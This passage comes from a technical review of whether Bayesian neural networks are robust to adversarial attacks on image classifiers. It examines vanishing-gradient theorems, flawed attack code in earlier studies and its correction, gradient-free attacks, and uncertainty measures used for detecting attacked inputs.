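Gradients along the line hardly changed with width, averaging between 1.2 and 1.3 for the HMC networks and about 1.5 for the SGD networks. The perpendicular gradients were much smaller. They were smallest in the widest HMC networks, although at $\sigma=0.4$ their average rose slightly between 16 and 64 neurons.

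Width alone accounts for part of the improvement, because the SGD network's perpendicular gradient also fell by a factor of 3.5. The comparison is also between an average of many networks and a single network. An ensemble of SGD networks would have been a better baseline, since averaging can cancel their gradients too. If the HMC prior gave both input weights equal variance, the reflection argument implies that the exact mean was zero at every width. The remaining HMC values would then come from sampling error, not from the networks' finite width.

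Both papers also claim robustness to attacks. In the 2020 experiments, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 250 posterior samples, the HMC network on MNIST reportedly kept 96% accuracy under FGSM and 97% under PGD, while random perturbations of the same size reduced accuracy to 85%. Random perturbations did more damage than both gradient attacks in three of the four combinations of dataset and inference method. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that vanishing gradients had made the attacks ineffective. It also shows that the attacks failed to find damaging perturbations within their budget, so the reported accuracies overstate robustness.

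The later paper reports 86.4% robust accuracy under PGD for an HMC network on MNIST, compared with 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for SGD. The HMC network was the least accurate of the three on clean images, at 91.4%, while the SGD network reached 98.4%. The paper also reports that ZOO, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs, was much less effective on the Bayesian networks. But ZOO estimates gradients from small changes in the input, so a flat region can hinder it too. Feng and colleagues later disputed the favourable results in this literature.

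The group compared more than 1,000 architectures and found that more accurate networks tended to be more robust to FGSM when trained with HMC, but less robust when trained with variational inference. They used a different attack strength for each training method, so the plots can't show which method was more robust overall.

### From a zero gradient to a robust prediction

Three equally weighted networks are enough to separate the two properties. Let $t$ be the distance an input moves in some direction, and let the networks' logits for the true label in a two-class problem be

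$$2+20t,\qquad 2-10t,\qquad 2-10t.$$

At $t=0$, every network gives the true label a probability of 0.88. The slopes of these probabilities add up to zero, so the average loss and the loss of the average prediction both have zero gradient. The predictions change quickly away from that point.

| $t$ | Network with slope 20 | Each network with slope −10 | Averaged probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
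| −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 0.36 | 2.03 |

The averaged probability falls below 0.5 at about $t=0.31$, and the classifier then gives the wrong label. Although the slopes cancel, the changes in probability don't, because the network with slope 20 is already confident and its probability can rise only slightly, while the probabilities from the other two can fall a long way.

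The gradient is zero at $t=0$, so it gives an FGSM attack no direction in which to perturb the input. PGD usually starts from a random nearby point, where the gradient is nonzero. It reaches $t=0.5$, where the label is wrong, from any positive start, and $t=-0.5$, where the label is still correct, from any negative start. The average loss is higher at $t=-0.5$, so an evaluator who keeps the restart with the highest average loss will discard the successful attack.

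Near the starting point, the variance of the gradient determines how quickly averaging reduces confidence. Suppose each network's logit along the chosen direction is approximately $a+g_st+\tfrac12h_st^2$, where the networks share the value $a$ and the slopes $g_s$ average zero. If $p$ is the true label's probability at $t=0$, the averaged probability is approximately

$$\bar p(t)\approx p+\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\Big[\bar h+(1-2p)\,\mathrm{Var}_s(g_s)\Big]t^2,$$

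where $\bar h$ is the average curvature. When $p$ is above 0.5, the variance term is negative, so disagreement between the slopes lowers the true label's probability in both directions. The input is then at a local peak of confidence unless the networks' own curvature compensates.

The three-network example lacks the pairwise symmetry in the theorem, because no network has a slope of −20 to match the slope of 20. Adding a mirror image of each network creates that symmetry. The six networks then give the true label an average probability of 0.516 at both $t=0.5$ and $t=-0.5$, just above the 0.5 needed to keep the label. More generally, if two networks have logits $a+bt$ and $a-bt$ with $a>0$, their average probability stays above 0.5. Pairwise symmetry therefore protects the label in a two-class problem with straight-line logits, although confidence can fall almost to 0.5.

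That protection depends on the logits being straight lines. Consider a mirrored pair with logits

$$2+10t-40t^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad2-10t-40t^2.$$

Their slopes at $t=0$ are 10 and −10, so the average gradient is zero. At $t=0.5$ the logits are −3 and −13, and the true label's average probability is about 0.02. By symmetry, it is also about 0.02 at $t=-0.5$.

With three classes, a zero average gradient doesn't guarantee robustness even when the logits are linear. Suppose one network has logits of 2 for the true label, $20t$ for one wrong label and $-10t$ for the other, and a second network has the same logits with $t$ replaced by $-t$. The gradients of the true label's probability cancel at $t=0$, where that probability is 0.79. At $t=0.5$ each network gives a high probability to a different wrong label, and the average probability of the true label is again about 0.02.

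The partner network in the 2020 proof has an opposite gradient only at the point under attack. The proof leaves the network's behaviour elsewhere largely unspecified, so the partner guarantees even less than a mirror image would. For data in a linear subspace, the reflected network is a true mirror image at every distance, but both networks may still fail at the same distance.

Some Gaussian processes are robust even to large moves off the subspace. With the common kernel $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, moving a distance $t$ off the subspace changes the posterior mean from $m(x)$ to $m(x)\,e^{-t^2/2\ell^2}$. The mean approaches zero but never changes sign, so a two-class classifier that uses this sign keeps its label. This follows from the kernel's shape at every distance, and a zero gradient on the subspace would not be enough to prove it.

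In the noise experiment of Izmailov and colleagues, described earlier, the noise that damaged the Bayesian average but not the MAP network lay along directions in which the training data barely vary. These are close to the directions in which the theorem predicts cancellation. The average gradient can therefore vanish in directions where Bayesian averaging makes a classifier more fragile.

### Conditions that rule out confident errors

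Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, rely instead on uncertainty away from the training data. They count an input as adversarial only if the classifier is confident about it. In a two-class problem, a prediction is confident if the probability of class 1 is below a threshold $\gamma$, such as 0.1, or above $1-\gamma$. An adversarial example is then either a meaningless input far from the data that gets a confident label, or a perturbed input that changes the prediction from one confident label to another.

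They require an idealised architecture. Each sampled network must give probability 1 to the correct label of every training input, and of every transformed version that keeps the same true label, such as a slightly shifted photograph. Since the averaged prediction is continuous, it remains confident and correct within some small ball around each of these inputs.

Outside the balls, the model must have enough epistemic uncertainty, which Gal and Smith measure as the mutual information between the label and the weights:

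$$I(x)=H\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\Big[H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\Big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero for a prediction made with complete certainty and highest when all labels are equally likely. The difference is large if the sampled networks make confident predictions that contradict one another. Everywhere outside the balls, $I(x)$ must exceed the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$.

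In the proof, any input inside a ball gets the correct label. Outside the balls, the predictive entropy is at least $I(x)$, so the averaged probability of class 1 lies between $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. The input then doesn't count as adversarial, because the prediction isn't confident.

With $\gamma=0.1$, the required mutual information is 0.325 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693 for two classes. If every sampled network were completely certain, at least one in ten would have to disagree with the rest at every point outside the balls. The three-network example satisfies this condition at $t=0.5$, where its mutual information is about 0.53. The classifier assigns the wrong label a probability of only 0.64 there, so Gal and Smith wouldn't count it as an adversarial example. A user who must act on every label would still get the wrong answer, so the guarantee is useful only if the system can decline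 to answer.

A model could also satisfy the uncertainty condition by rejecting nearly everything except its training inputs, which is why the architecture matters. Gal and Smith illustrate this with data on two concentric spheres, one for each class. A Bayesian network that treats all rotations of an input alike could learn the task from one training point per sphere. Without that invariance, an idealised Bayesian network would have no adversarial examples but would reject most valid points.

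For photographs, nobody has a complete list of the transformations that preserve the true label, so an engineer can't confirm that an architecture respects them all. Checking the uncertainty condition would require a lower bound on disagreement throughout a space with thousands of dimensions. Continuity guarantees that the balls exist but doesn't establish how large they are. Gal and Smith stress that their theorem doesn't prove that any network meets the conditions, and that some architectures can't meet them.

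They looked for approximate agreement with the theory on a synthetic dataset of 5,000 images. A generative model of the digits 0, 1 and 4 produced the images, so they could calculate how probable each one was under the data distribution. For a convolutional network sampled with HMC, mutual information was higher on less probable images, as the theory requires. They then ran an iterative attack with momentum against this network and an ordinary one, using random noise of the same size as a control.

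| Largest change per pixel | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The percentages are the share of test images whose label changed. Against the HMC network, the attack was barely more effective than noise. At the larger budget, the attacked images left that network uncertain, with an average entropy of 0.59, while the ordinary network was confidently wrong, with an entropy of 0.03. However, the attack drew only one posterior sample for each gradient, which makes the search noisy and may have weakened the attack. The HMC network was also much more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary one.

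Monte Carlo dropout failed the uncertainty condition. On MNIST, Gal and Smith mapped images onto a two-dimensional grid and found regions far from the training data where the dropout network had almost no epistemic uncertainty, although the HMC network did. They searched these regions for confident predictions and produced meaningless images that the dropout network labelled with a probability above 0.9. The search succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a gradient attack, though they generated only 15 images. The search used no gradients, so vanishing gradients would not have stopped it.

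## Are Bayesian networks harder to fool when the attack is computed correctly?

When researchers compute the attack correctly, the Bayesian networks they have tested are about as easy to fool as ordinary ones. Most of the evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who corrected the public code behind earlier robustness claims and reran the attacks. They also trained and attacked their own Bayesian networks. Their results leave little support for the claim that the usual approximations to the posterior protect an image classifier. The results are weaker evidence about exact posteriors, which researchers still can't compute for large networks.

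### Re-running the earlier attacks

Carbone and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks trained on MNIST kept more than 93% accuracy under attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with corrected code and 40 steps of PGD.

| Inference method | Attack code | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Original | about 95% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| HMC | Corrected | 95.9% | 11.6% | 2.19% |
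| Variational inference | Original | about 95% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Variational inference | Corrected | 97.4% | 51.5% | 0.07% |

The original figures already gave reason to doubt the attacks. PGD repeats the FGSM step many times, so it should lower accuracy at least about as much. Yet for both networks, PGD left slightly more images correctly classified than FGSM did.

The corrections may not explain the whole fall, because the perturbation budgets also differed. Carbone and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, while Feng and colleagues list 0.3 in their appendix for the corrected PGD attack, which lets each pixel change three times as much. Feng and colleagues do give one comparison at a matched budget. Code from a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on certified robustness contains two of the same faults and gives HMC a robust accuracy of 40% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues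 put the correct figure at around 6%, close to the result for their own HMC network.

### Gradients that round to zero

Gradient masking occurs when damaging inputs exist but the gradients are too small or misleading for an attack to find them. In the re-run of Carbone and colleagues' experiment, the masking had a partly numerical cause. The networks produced very large logits, and the computed gradient was exactly zero in a large share of cases.

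Neural network code usually stores numbers in single precision, which can't represent a positive number much smaller than $10^{-45}$. If the true label's logit is more than about 104 above every other logit, the softmax rounds the other probabilities to zero and the true label's probability to exactly 1. The derivatives of the softmax are products such as $p_y(1-p_y)$ and $p_yp_k$, so they all become zero. FGSM then adds $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$ to every pixel and returns the original image, which the evaluator counts as a successful defence.

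Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while they built the attack. A gap of 150 between two logits then becomes 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 and a usable derivative of 0.15. They tested the resulting images on the network without the rescaling. This matters because rescaling changes each sampled network's confidence, and so can change the label the average favours.

This kind of rounding is unrelated to the posterior and would also make an ordinary network with equally large logits appear robust.

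### Applying the softmax twice

Every implementation that Feng and colleagues examined applied the softmax function twice. This mistake is easy to make because a Bayesian classifier has to average probabilities, so its code usually returns probabilities. Standard attack libraries take logits as input and apply softmax again before computing the loss.

Let $\bar p_k$ be the averaged probability of class $k$ and $y$ the true label. The faulty loss is

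$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\bar p_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\bar p_k}}=\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\bar p_k}\Big)-\bar p_y.$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this loss has a narrow range. With ten classes and a completely confident prediction, one exponential equals $e$ and the other nine equal 1, so the loss is $\log(e+9)-1\approx1.46$ if the prediction is correct and $\log(e+9)\approx2.46$ if it is wrong. The correctly computed loss ranges from zero to infinity. The table assumes that all the remaining probability goes to one wrong label.

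| Averaged probability of the true label | Correct loss | Loss with a second softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.45 |
| 0 | infinite | 2.46 |

A ten-class loss that starts near 1.46 on confidently classified images therefore suggests this fault. With two classes, the faulty loss ranges from about 0.31 to 1.31.

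Feng and colleagues say that the second softmax weakens attacks by making the class probabilities more uniform. How much it weakens them depends on the attack. The gradient of the faulty loss is

$$\nabla_x\ell=-\nabla_x\bar p_y+\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\nabla_x\bar p_k,\qquad q_k=\frac{e^{\bar p_k}}{\sum_j e^{\bar p_j}}.$$

For a confident, correct prediction over ten classes, the faulty gradient is approximately $-0.85\,\nabla_x\bar p_y$, while the correct one is approximately $-\nabla_x\bar p_y$. Both point in the same direction, so FGSM would take the same step. Their lengths differ much more once the attack starts to succeed. At $\bar p_y=0.01$, the correct gradient is 100 times as long as $\nabla_x\bar p_y$, while the faulty one is about as long as $\nabla_x\bar p_y$. The shorter gradient hampers attacks whose steps depend on gradient length, but sign-based PGD doesn't use the length.

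The second softmax can partly offset another error. Carbone and colleagues' code averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss on their average prediction. With the second softmax, these two gradients are nearly the same, because the loss is almost linear in the probabilities.

Feng and colleagues corrected the faults together and reported only the combined effect. The calculations above suggest that rounding to zero weakened sign-based attacks more than the second softmax did, because it leaves them with no direction.

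### Attacking one random network

In 2021, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to Bayesian training to make the classifier more robust. Their evaluation had a different kind of fault. The code computed each attack gradient on one randomly drawn network, although the classifier predicts with an average over networks. Feng and colleagues instead computed the gradient from the loss of an average over 20 networks, and they removed the second softmax.

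Feng and colleagues also corrected the PGD step size to a tenth of the budget. The printed code uses a step of 100,000 on images whose pixels range from 0 to 1. After each step, the projection moves the pixels back to the edge of the budget, so the attack can test only the corners of the permitted region.

| Budget | Evaluation | Under FGSM | Under 15-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Original | 44.2% | 11.4% |
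| 0.16 | Corrected | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.30 | Original | 25.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.30 | Corrected | 8.6% | 0.04% |

The budget is the same within each pair of rows, so these results isolate the effect of the evaluation faults better than the re-run of Carbone and colleagues' experiment does. Even the flawed PGD attack broke most of the predictions. At a budget of 0.16, correcting the code lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points under FGSM but by only 7 under PGD. This may be because one-sample PGD draws a new network at each step, so a long attack averages over several networks, which is the reason Däubener and colleagues gave for its strength.

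### Four inference methods under the same attack

Faults in earlier code don't prove that Bayesian networks are fragile, so Feng and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They compared an ordinary network with Bayesian networks that used HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference. The attacker had full access to the posterior and differentiated the loss of the average prediction. Each attack step used ten posterior samples, and the final prediction used a hundred.

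The attacks use maximum-norm budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which are standard in the robustness literature. The table gives the accuracy of a small convolutional network with no attack, under FGSM and under 40-step PGD.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
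| HMC | 99.26% | 21.4% | 0.57% | 92.3% | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.2% | 0.52% | 93.0% | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 99.21% | 2.6% | 0.64% | 92.6% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.9% | 0.60% | 92.6% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.2% | 1.10% | 92.3% | 34.7% | 8.0% |

On MNIST, HMC and ordinary training gave almost the same clean accuracy. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.57% for the HMC network and 1.10% for the ordinary network, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The ordinary network's small advantage is not good evidence that Bayesian averaging does harm, because both classifiers had failed almost completely and Feng and colleagues did not tune the attacks to remove the last few correct answers.

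ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, gave the same result on CIFAR-10. Under PGD attack, the three Bayesian versions had between 4.2% and 5.3% accuracy, and the ordinary network had 4.7%. There was no HMC version because sampling a network of that size takes too much computation.

On CIFAR-10, the function-space network kept 43.9% accuracy under FGSM and the ordinary one only 24.0%, so testing with FGSM alone could have suggested a large Bayesian advantage. PGD almost eliminated that difference. On MNIST, networks that PGD reduced to about 1% accuracy or less had accuracies from 2.6% to 41.9% under FGSM.

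If an attack at a standard budget breaks every classifier, it can't reveal a modest difference between them. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at smaller budgets, while varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy changed considerably with these settings and with the random seed, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. This partly answers the objection that the main test was too severe. It also means that comparing one Bayesian network with one ordinary network at a small budget may mainly measure how they were tuned.

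In 2020 Däubener and colleagues had already described attacks on Bayesian networks that succeeded by estimating the gradient from several posterior samples. Arno Blaas's 2021 Oxford thesis, which Feng and colleagues cite, compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found no difference in robustness.

### How strong the HMC evidence is

The theoretical argument concerns exact posteriors, so HMC matters most to it, but HMC is also the least well documented part of the experiment by Feng and colleagues. They report in their appendix that the HMC network was trained on 10,000 MNIST images and reached about 96% test accuracy, but their main table gives 99.26%. The lower figure is close to the 95.9% in the re-run of Carbone and colleagues' experiment, so the appendix may describe a different network from the table. PGD broke both networks, so the discrepancy probably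 doesn't change the conclusion, but it makes the result harder to reproduce.

The stated network size is also inconsistent with the listed architecture. Feng and colleagues say that their HMC results cover only a convolutional network with 100,000 parameters. But the last pooling layer has at least $5\times5\times64=1{,}600$ outputs, each connected to 256 units, so those connections alone have at least 409,600 weights. Either way, the network is far smaller than a modern image classifier.

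The short sampling run is a more serious limitation. The appendix describes 100 discarded samples followed by 100 retained ones, each taking 20 steps of size 0.001. That gives a trajectory length of 0.02, as short as in Carbone and colleagues' MNIST experiment, so these chains may also have covered only a small part of the posterior. The experiment shows that a short HMC run doesn't make a small network robust, but chains that explore the posterior well might give a different result.

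### Attacks that need no gradient

If an attack fails because the gradients are useless, an attacker can search for damaging inputs without them. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) tested gradient-free attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Wicker and Laurenti had also worked on the 2020 paper that reported robustness, and the 2021 experiments started from that paper's claim that Bayesian gradients vanish.

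Their most effective method was a genetic algorithm. It adds random perturbations within the budget to an image and computes the Bayesian classifier's averaged prediction for each result. It then draws candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher loss from each pair, combines the winners, changes some of them at random and repeats. The attacker needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

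They also tried a surrogate attack, which trains an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian classifier's averaged predictions and then attacks that network with gradients. The third method was ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which estimates gradients from small changes in the input.

The tests covered five inference methods and 500 images per dataset, with perturbations of up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. Against HMC on MNIST, PGD left about 95% of predictions correct. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective, so in the worst case it left fewer than 60% correct. The surrogate attack also did considerably better than PGD, while ZOO did about as well as PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm was up to 30% more effective than PGD against the HMC networks.

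These results are strong evidence of gradient masking. For many images, PGD missed damaging perturbations within its budget. The MNIST budget was 0.1, the same as Carbone and colleagues used, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. The surrogate attack succeeded more often than PGD, even though it didn't use the Bayesian classifier while perturbing images. An ordinary network's gradients evidently pointed in damaging directions that the averaged Bayesian gradients did not reveal. ZOO's failure is also consistent with gradient masking, because flat regions hinder ZOO too.

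Yuan and colleagues attributed PGD's weakness to gradients cancelling across the posterior, but their experiment can't rule out a poorly specified attack as the cause. Their PGD took only five steps and followed the gradient of the average loss. The genetic algorithm scored candidates using the averaged prediction, so the two attacks differed in more than their use of gradients. If the networks also had very large logits, rounding could have produced some of the flat regions.

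Gradient attacks often worked well against the other inference methods. PGD reduced the accuracy of SWAG networks on MNIST to about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, it was the strongest attack against every method except HMC. Yuan and colleagues took this as a sign that better approximations of the posterior give more protection from gradient attacks. But weaker gradient masking in the other methods would produce the same pattern, whether or not their predictions were less robust.

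They also noted that, even under the genetic algorithm, their Bayesian networks were more robust than ordinary networks are usually reported to be. That comparison favours the Bayesian networks, because a random search through hundreds of pixel values can easily miss damaging inputs, while a gradient attack on an ordinary network usually finds them.

### What the defenders can still argue

Feng and colleagues criticise the experiments but do not dispute the theorems about vanishing gradients. They say that the theory does not seem to explain the robustness that the experiments appeared to show. The theorems apply to exact posteriors of extremely wide networks, so breaking a dropout network or a small network sampled with short HMC chains does not contradict them. A defender can reasonably say that nobody has yet tested the idealised case.

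The group's later paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, is more cautious than the first and warns that the protection depends on the quality of the posterior approximation. It reports the following accuracies on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.05.

| Training method | Clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Under the Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
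| HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |

HMC does best in every attack column despite its lower clean accuracy. However, these attacks follow the average-loss gradient, estimated from 50 posterior samples, and PGD takes only 15 steps. For an ordinary network, the average loss and the loss of the average are the same, so this choice of gradient weakens only the attacks on Bayesian networks. The paper's gradient-free test used ZOO, which had done no better than PGD against HMC on MNIST in the earlier experiments. It omitted the genetic algorithm, although Wicker and Laurenti had helped show it was stronger. These results leave open whether the HMC network was more robust or only harder to attack with the chosen methods.

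Even a successful test of the exact posterior would show only that one well-sampled posterior resists certain attacks at certain budgets, which is a narrower claim than the one many papers repeat. Practitioners mostly use approximations such as dropout and variational inference, which gave no meaningful protection in the corrected experiments.

### Comparisons published since

Carbone's group does not appear to have published a direct reply to the re-evaluation. Newer papers mostly study other questions, and their tests provide little new support for the claim of built-in robustness.

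*Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024) proposes a Bayesian method and claims that it improves robustness with little more computation than a single network. In the paper's FGSM tests on CIFAR-10, conventional ensembles were slightly more resistant than Bella. It is unclear from the robustness section whether the attack differentiated the loss of the average or averaged the separate losses. The lack of a multi-step attack is a bigger problem, since the function-space network described above also looked robust under FGSM but failed under PGD.

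*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis on classifiers that represent their own uncertainty, includes MNIST images perturbed by FGSM with budgets of up to 0.05. The largest of these is a sixth of the budget in the main MNIST test by Feng and colleagues, who found in their appendix that training choices and random seeds had a large effect at budgets this small. A difference between two classifiers is therefore not strong evidence about Bayesian averaging without many repeated runs.

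Arce and colleagues differentiate the averaged prediction itself, as Feng and colleagues recommend. They accept that Bayesian methods don't guarantee robustness, but say the vulnerability of Bayesian models is still debated. Their main aim is not to compare Bayesian classifiers with ordinary ones.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses 50 steps of PGD and an attack devised by Feng and colleagues. Its experiments compare ways of training Bayesian networks to resist attack, using variational inference throughout. They include no ordinary network as a baseline, so the results can't show whether averaging over the posterior adds any protection.

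## Can predictive uncertainty reveal attacked or unfamiliar inputs?

A Bayesian classifier that mislabels an input could still be safe to use if its uncertainty were high, because the system could then decline to answer or refer the input to a person. This works fairly well for unfamiliar inputs that nobody has tampered with, but it mostly fails against multi-step gradient attacks, which can lower the classifier's uncertainty as well as change its label. In the main comparison of inference methods, HMC networks resisted such attacks better than the others, but not well enough to be relied on.

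### Predictive entropy and its two parts

For averaged class probabilities $\bar p_1,\dots,\bar p_K$, the predictive entropy is

$$H[\bar p]=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\ln\bar p_k.$$

Its maximum is $\ln K$. Rearranging the definition of mutual information from Gal and Smith's conditions splits the predictive entropy into two terms:

$$H\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\Big[H\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\Big]+I(y;\theta\mid x,\mathcal D).$$

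The expected entropy is the average predictive entropy of the networks sampled from the posterior. Researchers usually treat it as aleatoric uncertainty, because it is high when each network's own prediction is uncertain. They usually treat the mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, as epistemic uncertainty.

In the earlier example, three posterior samples gave class 1 probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. The entropies of these predictions are 0.199, 0.673 and 0.325 nats, with an average of 0.399. The averaged probability of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.688, so the mutual information is 0.289. If all three samples gave 0.55 instead, the averaged prediction would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero.

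| Probabilities of class 1 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.688 | 0.399 | 0.289 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |

More training data might resolve the disagreement in the top row, but it would not help in the bottom row if the label really is close to a coin toss.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much knowing the weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe the same quantity as how much we would learn about the weights from seeing the label. This second description explains why mutual information is used in active learning, where an engineer chooses which inputs to have labelled next.

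Some detectors use the variance of the sampled probabilities instead. Smith and Gal showed that this variance, summed over the classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In the example, the summed variance is 0.243 and the exact mutual information is 0.289. The two scores should therefore often rank inputs similarly.

### Criticism of the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accepted in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that these measures look appealing, but found several inconsistencies in them. They also questioned whether total uncertainty should be the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists properties that mutual information lacks.

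One criticism of mutual information is that it isn't highest under complete ignorance. Suppose every probability of class 1 between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The predictive entropy is 0.693 and the expected entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is only 0.193. The three samples in the example give a higher value, and two networks that assign probability 1 to opposite labels give 0.693.

Another complaint is that mutual information can differ even when the gap between two networks' predictions is the same. It is 0.020 when they give class 1 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.075 when they give 0.8 and 1.0.

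*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* also says, apparently mistakenly, that mutual information doesn't reliably rise when the samples spread out around an unchanged average. Entropy is concave, so spreading the samples lowers their expected entropy while the predictive entropy stays the same. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. The example does expose a weakness in splitting predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information, because the expected entropy is supposed to measure noise in the data, but it falls even though the data haven't changed.

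In practice, aleatoric and epistemic scores often carry much the same information. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. A detector using either score would therefore rank most images in nearly the same order.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that averaging only a few networks limits the mutual information. Suppose that ten networks give class 1 an average probability of 0.99, so the predictive entropy is 0.056 nats. The mutual information is highest when nine networks are certain of class 1 and the tenth gives it a probability of 0.90, but it is then only 0.023, less than the expected entropy of 0.033. With a hundred networks, one could be certain of class 2 while the rest are certain of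 class 1, and the mutual information would be the full 0.056.

When the average over a few samples is confident, the epistemic score must therefore be lower than the aleatoric one, whatever the exact posterior is. For $N$ samples, this kind of restriction applies only when the expected entropy is at most $\ln2/N$. Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary lies for two classes, but for more classes they rely on a conjecture that their simulations support.

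They also trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters and treated three classes from each dataset as unfamiliar. Larger networks detected the unfamiliar classes better, but the share of predictive entropy due to mutual information fell to about 20%. Expected entropy was often a better detector than mutual information, even though mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, which should reveal unfamiliar classes. Averaging more networks raised mutual information's share. Part of that rise corrects a sampling bias, because a small set of networks underestimates mutual information on average.

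### Replies and alternatives

Most replies change the measure instead of answering the objections. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes a separate measure for each label. With variance as the measure, the split for class $k$ is

$$\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_k(1-p_k)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that one sampled network gives to the class. In the three-sample example, the total of 0.248 consists of 0.126 aleatoric and 0.122 epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic term depends only on the spread, so the pairs 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 and 1.0, both score 0.01.

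*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* adopts this version and says it avoids the listed problems. But if complete ignorance means that all probabilities are equally plausible, the problem remains, because the variance is then 0.083, lower than the 0.25 for two networks that contradict each other with certainty.

Another response is to divide mutual information into contributions from each class, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* does. An engineer can then see whether the classes the networks disagree about are harmless or dangerous to confuse. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* calls the standard measure "conceptually pleasing", which fairly describes its definition but doesn't address the examples above.

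These objections matter most to someone who wants to know why a prediction is uncertain. They matter less for a detector, which works if attacked or unfamiliar inputs score higher than ordinary ones under whichever measure it uses.

### Selective prediction and its score

Selective prediction turns an uncertainty measure into a decision. The classifier answers if

$$H\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\big]\le\tau$$

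and declines otherwise. A low threshold $\tau$ rejects more inputs. If the rejected inputs are mainly the ones that the classifier would get wrong, accuracy on the remaining inputs rises.

Feng and colleagues measured this with average selective accuracy (ASA). They rejected the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the test set, computed the accuracy on the rest each time, and averaged the results. To test attack detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If the classifier labels every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, random rejection gives an ASA of 50%. They put the best possible score in this case at 87.5% and the worst at 12.5%.

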